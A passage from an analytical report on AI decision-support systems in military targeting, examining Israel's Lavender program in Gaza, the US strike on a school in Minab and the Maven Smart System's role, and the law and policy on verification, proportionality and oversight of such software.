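In February 2025 the Associated Press reported from internal company records that the army's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models had risen in March 2024 to nearly 200 times its level before the attack (carried in Fortune, 2025). The article is evidence of the extent of the army's commercial AI use, but the figure does not show how much of that use involved targeting.

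More testimony came in September 2026 with the documentary *NAZA*, whose title is Israeli military shorthand for collateral damage. Screen Daily writes that it includes interviews with 24 intelligence officers and soldiers, all confidential sources. One says that 20 civilian deaths "became a benchmark", according to The National (2026). In *‘NAZA’*, an essay about the film, its directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), call the killing of civilians calculated and intentional. But The Film Verdict notes that they based the film on investigations from 2023 to 2025 by +972, Local Call and the Guardian. Some of the 24 may be people Abraham had already quoted, so they should not be added to the earlier six.

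Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* argues instead that estimating civilian deaths does not prove an intention to cause them. For example, an estimate can lead a commander to attack from another direction so that the blast faces open ground instead of a neighbouring house. The article concludes that the real dispute is over the limits commanders set and the reliability of the estimates. That seems right, since both sides agree the army predicted civilian deaths before it struck.

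Official investigations have looked at individual attacks rather than Lavender's error rate. PBS reported in August 2026 that the Israeli military had opened criminal investigations into the killings of Hind Rajab, a young girl, and of Palestinian paramedics. The military decided against a criminal investigation into the April 2024 strikes that killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers, saying that it had mistaken people in the convoy for armed Hamas members. Such investigations can establish who misidentified whom in a particular attack, but finding Lavender's error rate would require examining a sample drawn from its whole list.

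### What a 10% error rate would mean

A 10% error rate on a list of 37,000 people means that 3,700 were wrongly marked, but only if the rate is the share of marked people who were not militants. Abraham's sources describe this kind of measurement, saying that intelligence staff took a random sample of people Lavender had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas.

But "90% accurate" could also mean that a program classifies 90% of the whole population correctly. Gaza had about 2.3 million people. Suppose 30,000 of them were militants and the program was wrong about 10% of militants and 10% of civilians. It would mark 27,000 militants and 227,000 civilians, so nearly nine in ten people on the list would be civilians. The list would also be about seven times as long as the one the officers describe, which makes this reading implausible for Lavender. But an officer who had heard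 only the 90% figure could not have known which meaning applied.

The reported sample has problems of its own:

- **Size:** If staff checked 300 people, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 7% to 13%, or about 2,400 to 5,000 people on the full list.
- **Threshold:** B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores. Suppose 20,000 people passed a high threshold and 10% of them were errors, and a lower threshold then added 17,000 people of whom 40% were errors. The list would contain 8,800 errors, or 24%, and the old test would still say 10%.
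- **Definition:** The staff reportedly checked for "affiliation with Hamas", which also ran Gaza's government. A source who worked with the developers said that the training data included employees of its Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A police officer could count as a correct result in the sample and still be a civilian.
- **Independence:** If the staff relied on the same phone records as Lavender, they could have repeated its mistakes.
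- **Changes after the test:** B. said that most errors arose when a Hamas member gave his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. A phone that changed hands after the check would not appear in the result.

Not all of the 37,000 people on the list died. B. said the army "took out thousands of people" with the automated systems but gave no exact number.

### What the software did and what the rules allowed

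One officer gave Abraham the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians. Suppose the army bombs 100 such houses, everyone inside dies, and ten of the 100 marked men are really civilians. The strikes kill 1,010 civilians. Perfect identification would have prevented ten of the strikes and saved 110 of those civilians. The other 900 would still have died, because ten civilian deaths per junior target was within the reported limit.

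People set that limit. They also decided to attack junior members at home. According to three of Abraham's sources, they chose to use unguided bombs for these attacks because precise ones were expensive. Militaries have set different limits in other campaigns. Peter Gersten, an American general in the campaign against Islamic State, said that the number of civilian deaths allowed in a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission from the head of Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. A former Israeli military lawyer told Dwoskin that in 2014 Israel accepted one civilian death for a high-level target.

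The software still mattered, because it let the army apply a permissive rule to tens of thousands of people instead of a few dozen. One officer told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative when the number of attacks fell. Ben Daniel argues that Israel's leaders intended to kill on a large scale and that AI gave them the means. Without the software, the army might have made fewer strikes, or it might have bombed with even less information. In Ben Daniel's account of the cabinet discussion, Netanyahu said that he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down.

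Software also produced some of the estimates that commanders compared with their limits. Dwoskin describes a unit that estimated how many people remained around some 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby mast and divided by the number of people who normally lived in the district. If the result was 25% or less, the system showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision.

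Suppose 500 of a district's 1,000 residents are still there, and half of those 500 are children without phones. The mast detects 250 phones, so the system calculates that 25% of residents remain and marks the district green, when the true figure is 50%. An undercount like this loosens the limit on civilian deaths without anyone deciding to change it. In June 2025, +972 Magazine reported that the army was still declaring neighbourhoods "green" with an algorithm it knew to be inaccurate, and that the resulting strikes had killed hundreds of civilians in a few weeks.

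### Which conditions of control were missing?

Of the four working conditions for control, the evidence is strongest on independent information. If soldiers attacked people without confirming Lavender's predictions, they had nothing to check its score against. Checking that the target was male could not distinguish a civilian man from a militant. Abraham and Dwoskin both report this, citing people who took part in the work or knew about it, though some of their anonymous sources could be the same.

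An analyst could click on a prediction to see the information behind it, but former officials told Dwoskin that the daily reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. One of them doubted that the people who wrote the reports knew the difference. A commander who did not know that a program had produced a finding could not ask how often the program was wrong.

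The accounts conflict on how much time reviewers had, which probably depended on the unit, the week and the target's rank. It is least clear whether reviewers could reject a target without penalty. B. said that superiors "really shouted at us" to bring more targets, and Dwoskin's sources say that Unit 8200 had removed several leaders whom it considered resistant to AI. Neither account shows what happened to an analyst who rejected a name on the list.

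## What went wrong in the strike on the school at Minab?

No rule allowed the American strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, whereas much of the civilian harm in Gaza came from rules that allowed it. Military experts interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said that staff would have taken the building off the target list if they had identified it as a school.

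The strike came on the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. Klare reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on MSS to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons.

### The morning of the strike

The Associated Press (AP) reconstructed the events from satellite images, video and interviews in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The school stood in the same walled compound as a base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. The building had belonged to the base until Iran fenced it off and converted it into a school more than a decade ago. Some pupils were children of Guard officers, and others came from local families.

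The strike happened on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. After bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, the teachers in Minab decided to send the children home and telephoned their parents. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. Many parents were still on their way when the first missile hit. An injured teacher said this was at about 11:16 and that the second missile came less than a minute later (Airwars incident record, 2026). UN investigators found that the first missile hit the ground floor and the second hit the floor above, where some of the children had gone (YAC News, *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab*, 2026). Iran's education ministry counted three strikes on the school rather than two.

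The missiles were Tomahawks, long-range cruise missiles that fly to coordinates chosen in advance. Amnesty International found that guided weapons also hit 12 other structures in the Guard compound, so the school seems to have been one of many aim points in an attack on the whole site.

| Source | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| American press, 11 March | at least 175 | "scores" |
| Iranian state media, March | 168 | most |
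| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, updated October | at least 157 | 123 |

Airwars has the best-documented minimum, 157 deaths, because its researchers identified each person by name. The dead were 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff. Airwars gives a range of 157 to 168 deaths. The prosecutor lowered Iran's own figure from 168 to 156, so he is unlikely to have been inflating the toll.

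### How the school stayed on the target list

The US military develops targets from an official database called MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation into the Minab entry. MIDB listed the building as a military site. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in another digital tool that was not linked to MIDB. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. An automated replacement for MIDB is years behind schedule.

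A US official gave the AP a similar account. One analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before the strike, but staffs and agencies did not properly share the discovery with each other. The people who developed the target did not know that the building was a school.

Old satellite pictures also contributed, though perhaps less than early reports suggested. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. But commercial images show that walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by 2017, and that the site had a football pitch and playground markings in 2018, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). If both reports are right, the military's pictures were recent enough to show a school, and either nobody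 recognised it or nobody looked closely. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers who did not compare new pictures with older ones would have had little reason to doubt the database.

The no-strike list should have provided separate protection. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon created in 2022 on the orders of Congress, had been updating the list until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office. Wes Bryant, who ran the office's assessments of civilian harm, told the AP that people at the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date, so the problem predated the cuts.

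The cuts extended beyond that office. According to Bloomberg, the Pentagon cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, leaving fewer than 20 people across the department. The team at Central Command, which ran the war, shrank from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist assessed the Minab site before the attack.

The target still had to pass the ordinary reviews. Former military leaders told Albergotti that the compound would have been a deliberate target, on a list that Central Command had built over decades and military lawyers had examined. People would normally look at such a target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed something odd, they could ask for computer-vision software to compare satellite images for changes. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for that comparison.

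An additional, optional step, target vetting, checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it ordered vetting. Reviewers also had many targets to check. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites a Washington Post report that staff added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the attack.

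In July CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in a database that intelligence on targets in Iran was outdated, according to Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026). Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the story, so its summary calls for caution. If the report is accurate, the failure was considerably worse, because commanders went ahead after the system had flagged some of its records as outdated.

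### Was AI to blame?

In March the New York Times reported a preliminary finding that Central Command officers had created the strike's coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The report, as relayed by Futurism, added that investigators were examining whether AI models or other data-processing programs had contributed. Officials told the Times that the strike resulted from human error whether or not such programs played a part. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 11 March that Central Command would not comment on AI's role during the investigation.

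A week later, Albergotti went further and argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a program could have detected the new walls or found the school online. Reuters had found it in Iranian business listings. He also wrote that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the compound was a fixed site the military had known about for years.

That is a good argument about what software could have done, but it does not establish what the software in use did. A program may catch a wrong database entry by comparing satellite pictures, but it will repeat the error if it instead takes the database as its starting point.

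Some early reports focused on Claude, the language model inside MSS. The Decoder cites reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently had no decisive role in selecting the school. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to choose targets in Iran. No public evidence connects Claude to the targeting of the school.

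The case against MSS became stronger in September, when Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's unreleased internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes the findings. Military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and MSS then recommended it for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted the system's recommendations too much, and work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars.

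Erfan adds that some of the staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do for Minab. If staff missed the problem because Maven did not flag it, that would be an error of omission, which training did not reduce in Skitka's experiments. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

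If both accounts are true, the staff relied on the software for a check that its maker did not consider one of its functions. The analysts responsible for keeping the database accurate had missed the change. Most of the specialists who might have looked for a school had lost their posts. This resembles the tracing problem in the warehouse case, where an engineer knew about a fault and a commander accepted responsibility, but nobody did both.

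If the compound had been on Central Command's list for years, MSS probably did not discover it. "Recommended" may mean that the software picked it from the list, ranked it highly and put it in the plan for the first day. In that case, MSS helped turn an existing false belief that the building was military into a strike, and may have made the record look more reliable than it was.

The accounts from March and September are therefore easier to reconcile than their headlines suggest. The officials in March explained where the error came from, and Bloomberg's sources in September also explained why nobody caught it. Bloomberg's sources were probably better informed, since they took part in the review, but they were all anonymous and could have reasons to spread the blame. They listed over-reliance on AI alongside outdated intelligence and staff cuts, and the Pentagon declined to comment, so Erfan's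 headline that the Pentagon blamed AI is inaccurate.

The military has consistently said that people made the decisions, though Admiral Cooper acknowledged in March that AI tools had helped to pick targets (Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*). On 23 October David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a person had made the final call at Minab, but this was his own assessment, not evidence from the inquiry. Bloomberg did not report that software had ordered the attack. The dispute is over how much the approver's decision added to the recommendation.

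### Was the strike a war crime?

The UN Human Rights Council set up a fact-finding mission on Iran in 2022 to investigate the government's crackdown on protesters. In September 2026 the mission's three independent experts reported that they had "reasonable grounds to believe" the United States had committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. They reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd on the same day as the Minab strike. The Lamerd strike killed 22 people, and Central Command denies carrying it out. The mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity. Its report is not legally binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

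The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, so it was not hit by a stray missile or as collateral damage from an attack on the base. It found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. According to the mission's report, the US failed to do "everything feasible to verify" that the building was a military objective (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*).

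The missiles hit the building they were aimed at, but lawyers call even an accurate attack indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective. The attackers apparently thought they were striking a military objective, so the mission's case depends heavily on their state of mind. It argued that they went beyond negligence and acted recklessly, "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as quoted in Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026).

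On the public evidence, the weakest part of the case for recklessness is the claim that those involved knew about a substantial risk. If they all believed the record was current, they were careless, but it is harder to say that they knew about such a risk. If commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, as CNN reportedly found, the argument for recklessness is much stronger. Rona (2026) argues in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

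Amnesty International said the evidence pointed to a failure to take feasible precautions, a serious breach of IHL that requires less proof of what anyone was thinking. A state can be responsible for such a breach even if no individual is guilty of a crime. The legal scholars Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) examine whether the strike violated IHL in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, and American accountability for it in *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*. Orenstein (2026) had already argued in March, in *When Intelligence Fails*, that the law requires the military to take the strike seriously so that it can reform and prevent another.

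The US government has rejected the mission's findings without answering them in detail. A White House spokesperson said that only the Iranian regime had committed war crimes, and the State Department said it gave the report no credibility because of the council's bias, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission had written to Washington three times and received no reply (Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*).

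### Would a slower review have caught the error?

A slower review of the same kind probably would not have caught the error. The wrong entry was years old, and people had looked at the building several times when there was no war and no hurry. Another officer reading the same file would have seen the same label, however long he spent on it. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. That decline began well before MSS was in wide use.

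A different kind of review, one that searched public maps and listings for schools, clinics and other civilian sites, might well have caught the error, and it need not have been slow. At five minutes each, checking 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours, or roughly one working day for ten people, the size of Central Command's civilian-harm team before the cuts. The one person left would have needed two weeks. Some searches would take longer, especially in Persian, but the military had been developing targets in Iran for years.

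Software could have done a first check even faster. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to examine. Central Command expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. So the case does not support removing software from targeting altogether, even if it counts against how Central Command used MSS.

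The attack might still have gone differently without MSS. Staff could not have expected the software to find stale records, so some of them might have checked the records themselves. Central Command might also have planned fewer strikes for the first day. If one entry in 1,000 contains a mistake like this, a force will make such a strike about once every ten days if it hits 100 targets a day, and about once a day if it hits 1,000. The slower pace would give commanders a chance to discover the first mistake and recheck the remaining targets.

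The last possibility is that a slower campaign would have struck the same building at another time. Iran closed its schools about an hour before the missiles hit, and parents were already collecting their children. The same mistake that afternoon or the next day would probably have destroyed a nearly empty school. The military would still have failed to verify the target, but far fewer people would have died. That would have been luck, because a slower campaign could equally have scheduled the strike for a school morning.

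### What did the approver know?

Independent information was the working condition of control that failed most clearly. The reviews, the target list and Maven's recommendation all seem to have depended on the same database entry. An approver who counted them as three separate confirmations would have made the same mistake as with the copied report in the warehouse case. The one piece of evidence that contradicted the entry was in a tool that did not feed into the database.

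The people involved also seem to have misunderstood the basis of the advice, at least if some of them thought Maven was checking for stale data. They may have lacked time too, though this is less certain. The building had been on file for years, but the final review may have been very short because there were so many targets to finalise. There is no public evidence on whether an officer could have refused to approve the target, or held it back for more checks, without damaging their career.

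The Pentagon's inquiry could answer much of this. Investigators began it in March and interviewed service members who took part in the strike, but the military delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In May Cooper told Congress that the attack on the school "correlated" with an American strike. In June President Trump said that "mistakes are made" but that he did not think the United States was responsible. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for the 2021 Kabul drone strike within a month.

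In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold back the Minab findings until after the midterm elections. Jason Crow, a Democratic congressman, had asked Hegseth to give a release date by 26 October. On 23 October the findings were still unpublished and the Pentagon had announced no date.

Several questions depend on records that only the military has:

- **The screen:** Did MSS show the age of the database entry and the imagery, and did the approver see it?
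- **The recommendation:** Did the software only rank a site already on the list, or did it add evidence that the site was military? Did a language model summarise any of the files?
- **The vetting:** Did anyone order the optional check of the intelligence, and if so, what did that person examine?
- **The warnings:** Which commanders, if any, bypassed alerts about outdated data, and did any alert concern Minab?
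- **The reason for the strike:** Ynet carries a Reuters report that the US had intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. The accounts of the UN report by the AP and Lotz do not mention this. If it is true, someone had fresh information about the location and still did not discover that it was a school.

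## What do law and policy require?

The UN mission that faulted the United States over Minab applied a rule that predates targeting software. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The United States, Israel and Iran have never ratified the treaty, but most governments accept its main targeting rules as customary law, which binds every state. The duty falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so the people who use a DSS keep all of it, however much of the checking the software does.

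### Verifying a target when software supplies the facts

"Feasible" is a standard of effort. Many governments read it as what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so a commander who checks properly and is still wrong has not broken the rule. If a launcher may fire within minutes, a second look at the video might be all that is feasible. In the warehouse case, the staff had three days, ample time to open two reports and discover that one copies the other. An approver given only four minutes could plead lack of time, but the duty also covers the planners, who could not.

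If doubt remains, the Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian, and to presume that a school, a house or another normally civilian building is not in military use. It does not specify, as a percentage, how much doubt is enough. Britain ratified the treaty on the understanding that the presumption about people applies only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information. Under the Pentagon's law-of-war manual, as revised in 2023, commanders are to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available indicates otherwise.

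So a display of "80% military" is not enough to answer the legal question. Whether 20% doubt is too much probably depends on what else the staff could have checked and what the enemy might have done in the meantime.

Lawyers judge these decisions by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. One source of the test is the 1948 trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops had devastated northern Norway. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because he had honestly feared a Soviet advance that never came. The test protects an honest mistake only if it was also reasonable. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available to him or her".

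Reasonable use of a DSS probably includes finding out how often its recommendations have been wrong. A commander has a good defence if he asked and received a false answer, but a much weaker one if he never asked, particularly if his own staff knew the software had already made mistakes.

Better technology can also raise the standard. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor wrote that commanders must direct their forces to use "available technical means" to identify targets. If a program can compare ten years of satellite pictures in a minute, that comparison becomes feasible, and a force will find it harder to justify skipping it. A force that uses software to find targets but not to look for schools can therefore be in a weaker legal position.

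### Why proportionality resists a score

Software can help estimate the civilian harm that the proportionality rule requires commanders to weigh, for example by estimating how many people are in a block of flats at three in the morning. But a single expected death toll can hide how the risk is distributed. A strike that will almost certainly kill four people and a strike with a 5% chance of killing 80 both have an expected toll of four, yet a commander could reasonably approve one and refuse the other.

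The military advantage is even harder to put into a database. Destroying the rockets is worth more the night before an enemy offensive than the night before a ceasefire, and the difference may depend partly on a plan that only a few officers know about.

Military advantage and civilian harm have no common unit, even when both are estimated perfectly. Suppose a program gives a warehouse 70 points for military advantage, deducts five for each expected civilian death, and recommends any strike that scores at least 40. With four expected deaths, the warehouse scores 50 and the program recommends the strike. If the deduction were ten points, the warehouse would score 30 and the program would not recommend it. Whoever chose five instead of ten made the legal judgement for every later strike before knowing the facts of any of them.

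People also disagree about how much civilian harm a military advantage can justify. The committee that reviewed the bombing of Yugoslavia doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give the same relative values to military advantage and civilian injury. It left the decision to the "reasonable military commander" and accepted that people would disagree about close cases. A decision-support system can still show the expected deaths, the range of uncertainty and the military purpose separately, and let the person accountable for the decision weigh them.

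### Does a DSS need a weapons review?

Article 36 of the Protocol requires each party to review any "new weapon, means or method of warfare" before adopting it, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

The case for reviewing a DSS is based on the phrase "means or method", which covers more than weapons. A force that chooses its targets with software is arguably using a new method of fighting. A review would also let lawyers examine the software itself, including its labels and thresholds, before anyone used it, whereas the rules on verification and proportionality apply to each attack separately.

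One argument against reviewing a DSS is that it does not itself injure anyone. Armies do not review maps, radios or intelligence courses, though all of these affect what they attack. A DSS would also nearly always pass, because someone who checks its recommendations carefully could use almost any such program lawfully. Commanders might then mistake a pass for proof that the system is accurate. And software changes so quickly that a review of one version may not hold for the next.

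Legal reviews of weapons under Article 36 should probably cover decision-support programs only if they affect who is attacked. A program that nominates or ranks targets should be reviewed based on its error rates in the places where the force intends to use it, while a program that schedules fuel deliveries needs no such review. The United States has no treaty duty under Article 36, but it reviews the legality of its weapons as a matter of policy, so it also has to decide which programs to review.

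### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012. The updated version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires appropriate levels of human judgement but does not define "appropriate". It distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to engage only targets an operator has selected.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems has no specific rules for decision-support systems, and it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Yet its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that decision-support systems also perform, such as identifying potential targets and cueing them to operators. The same algorithm could therefore be covered inside a missile launcher but not on an analyst's laptop. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as weapons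 together with related equipment, so a lawyer could argue that the Maven Smart System (MSS) is part of the weapon systems it sends orders to, but the directive does not settle the point.

Coverage would make a limited difference. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Developers would still have to test the system in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, retest it after changes, and use data sources that the relevant personnel can understand and audit. With auditable sources, personnel might have discovered the copied report on the warehouse. At present, only the Pentagon's broader ethical principles for AI clearly apply to a DSS, and they require "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

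The classification also depends on how people intend to use the weapon. Just Security noted in July 2026 that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A commander could presumably change that classification without changing the software.

President Trump ordered a revision on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and requires a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline or how a new text would treat decision support.

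The memorandum covers all AI used in national security, including decision-support systems. It requires systems to be reliable and controllable, but it counts a system as controllable if people can monitor how it works and what results it produces, and correct it when necessary. A system could therefore meet the definition because an officer reads damage reports and has a faulty model retrained, even if nobody exercised judgement before the strike.

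Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the revision would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting recommendations from causing attacks on American troops. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande propose that the revised directive count software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. MSS would fall outside that definition as long as a person approves each strike. But Bondar and Mande also want the directive to cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which would seem to include MSS.

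Congress may legislate instead. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law for autonomous weapons and military AI, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The bill would also require supervision by a human operator, a way to intervene, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a register of failures and near misses. The records would let investigators trace a wrong recommendation to its source. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. The Pentagon's testing office, which would check that the systems work, faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

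American allies use different wording. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, notes that British defence policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles refer to judgement, care and clear human responsibility. Both cover military AI in general, so they avoid the directive's gap, but they leave open much the same question of how much oversight is enough.

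### May a supplier set its own limits?

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth required companies supplying AI to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance, as Liang describes. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate it a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

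Courts have reached different conclusions about two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under different laws. A federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

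A supplier may know better than its customer where a model fails. A contract that permits "any lawful use" also leaves the customer to resolve every open question in the law, including how much doubt is acceptable. The government can reply that voters did not choose the company, and that a commander must be able to rely on a tool in the middle of an operation. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, links the June memorandum to this concern. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on.

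These positions are partly compatible, because a contract can forbid a use without giving the supplier the ability to turn the system off, though the supplier might then learn of a breach only afterwards. Anthropic's limits also concerned fully autonomous weapons, so they would not by themselves have stopped MSS from recommending a target for a person to approve.

### The Political Declaration and the UN talks

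In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 governments have endorsed. It covers military AI generally, including decision support, but is not legally binding. One clause asks states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Training is only a partial remedy, since it did not reduce errors of omission in Skitka's experiment. The Declaration also recommends legal reviews of military AI, so a government can endorse reviewing a DSS without conceding that Article 36 requires it.

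Talks on binding rules have concentrated on autonomous weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. In its August 2026 *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, the ICRC welcomed the draft elements that the treaty's expert group had prepared. The group adopted its report in September. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), changes made before adoption had greatly weakened the report.

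The treaty's Review Conference met in Geneva in November. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold, a critic of the outcome, describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were removed by half past three.

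The expert group has two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The parties will decide later whether the instrument should be binding. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States had favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

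Even the stronger proposal might have done little about decision support. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of autonomous weapons probably will not know who or what they will hit. The user of a DSS normally knows what the target is supposed to be, but the problem is that this belief may be wrong.

In June 2026, governments held informal UN exchanges in Geneva on AI in the military domain as a whole, a subject broad enough to include decision-support systems. The exchanges were not treaty negotiations.

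### Extend the rules, write new ones, or use existing law?

One proposal is to extend the rules for autonomous weapons to decision-support systems. This would stop a military from avoiding the rules by adding a person who approves everything the system recommends. Standards for testing and records would transfer easily. But a rule that a person must approve each attack would add nothing, because an ordinary decision-support system already satisfies it. A wider treaty would also need the agreement of governments that have just refused to negotiate a narrower one.

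Separate rules for decision support could fit the problem more closely. They could limit how many targets a program may nominate in a day, or require the screen to show how old each source is. The standard that Amoroso and colleagues propose is one example. It would be hard to define which software such rules cover, since a spreadsheet that ranks buildings is also decision support. Foreign inspectors could hardly check compliance either, because armed forces keep their software and target files secret.

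Relying on existing law avoids the wait for new rules, because the duties of verification and proportionality already apply, whatever the technology. But these duties apply to particular attacks, and outsiders rarely learn how a target was chosen. The law requires forces to do everything feasible to verify a target, without specifying what that means when a system marks a possible target with a yellow box and a score of 0.62. Each force therefore decides for itself and seldom publishes its answer.

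The three approaches are compatible. Existing law contains the main obligation, and national rules on testing and records could make it enforceable sooner than a treaty could. The Senate committee's requirement to keep target-selection data does not depend on agreement with Russia, but it would bind only the United States, and a later Congress could repeal it.

### Who answers for a wrong recommendation?

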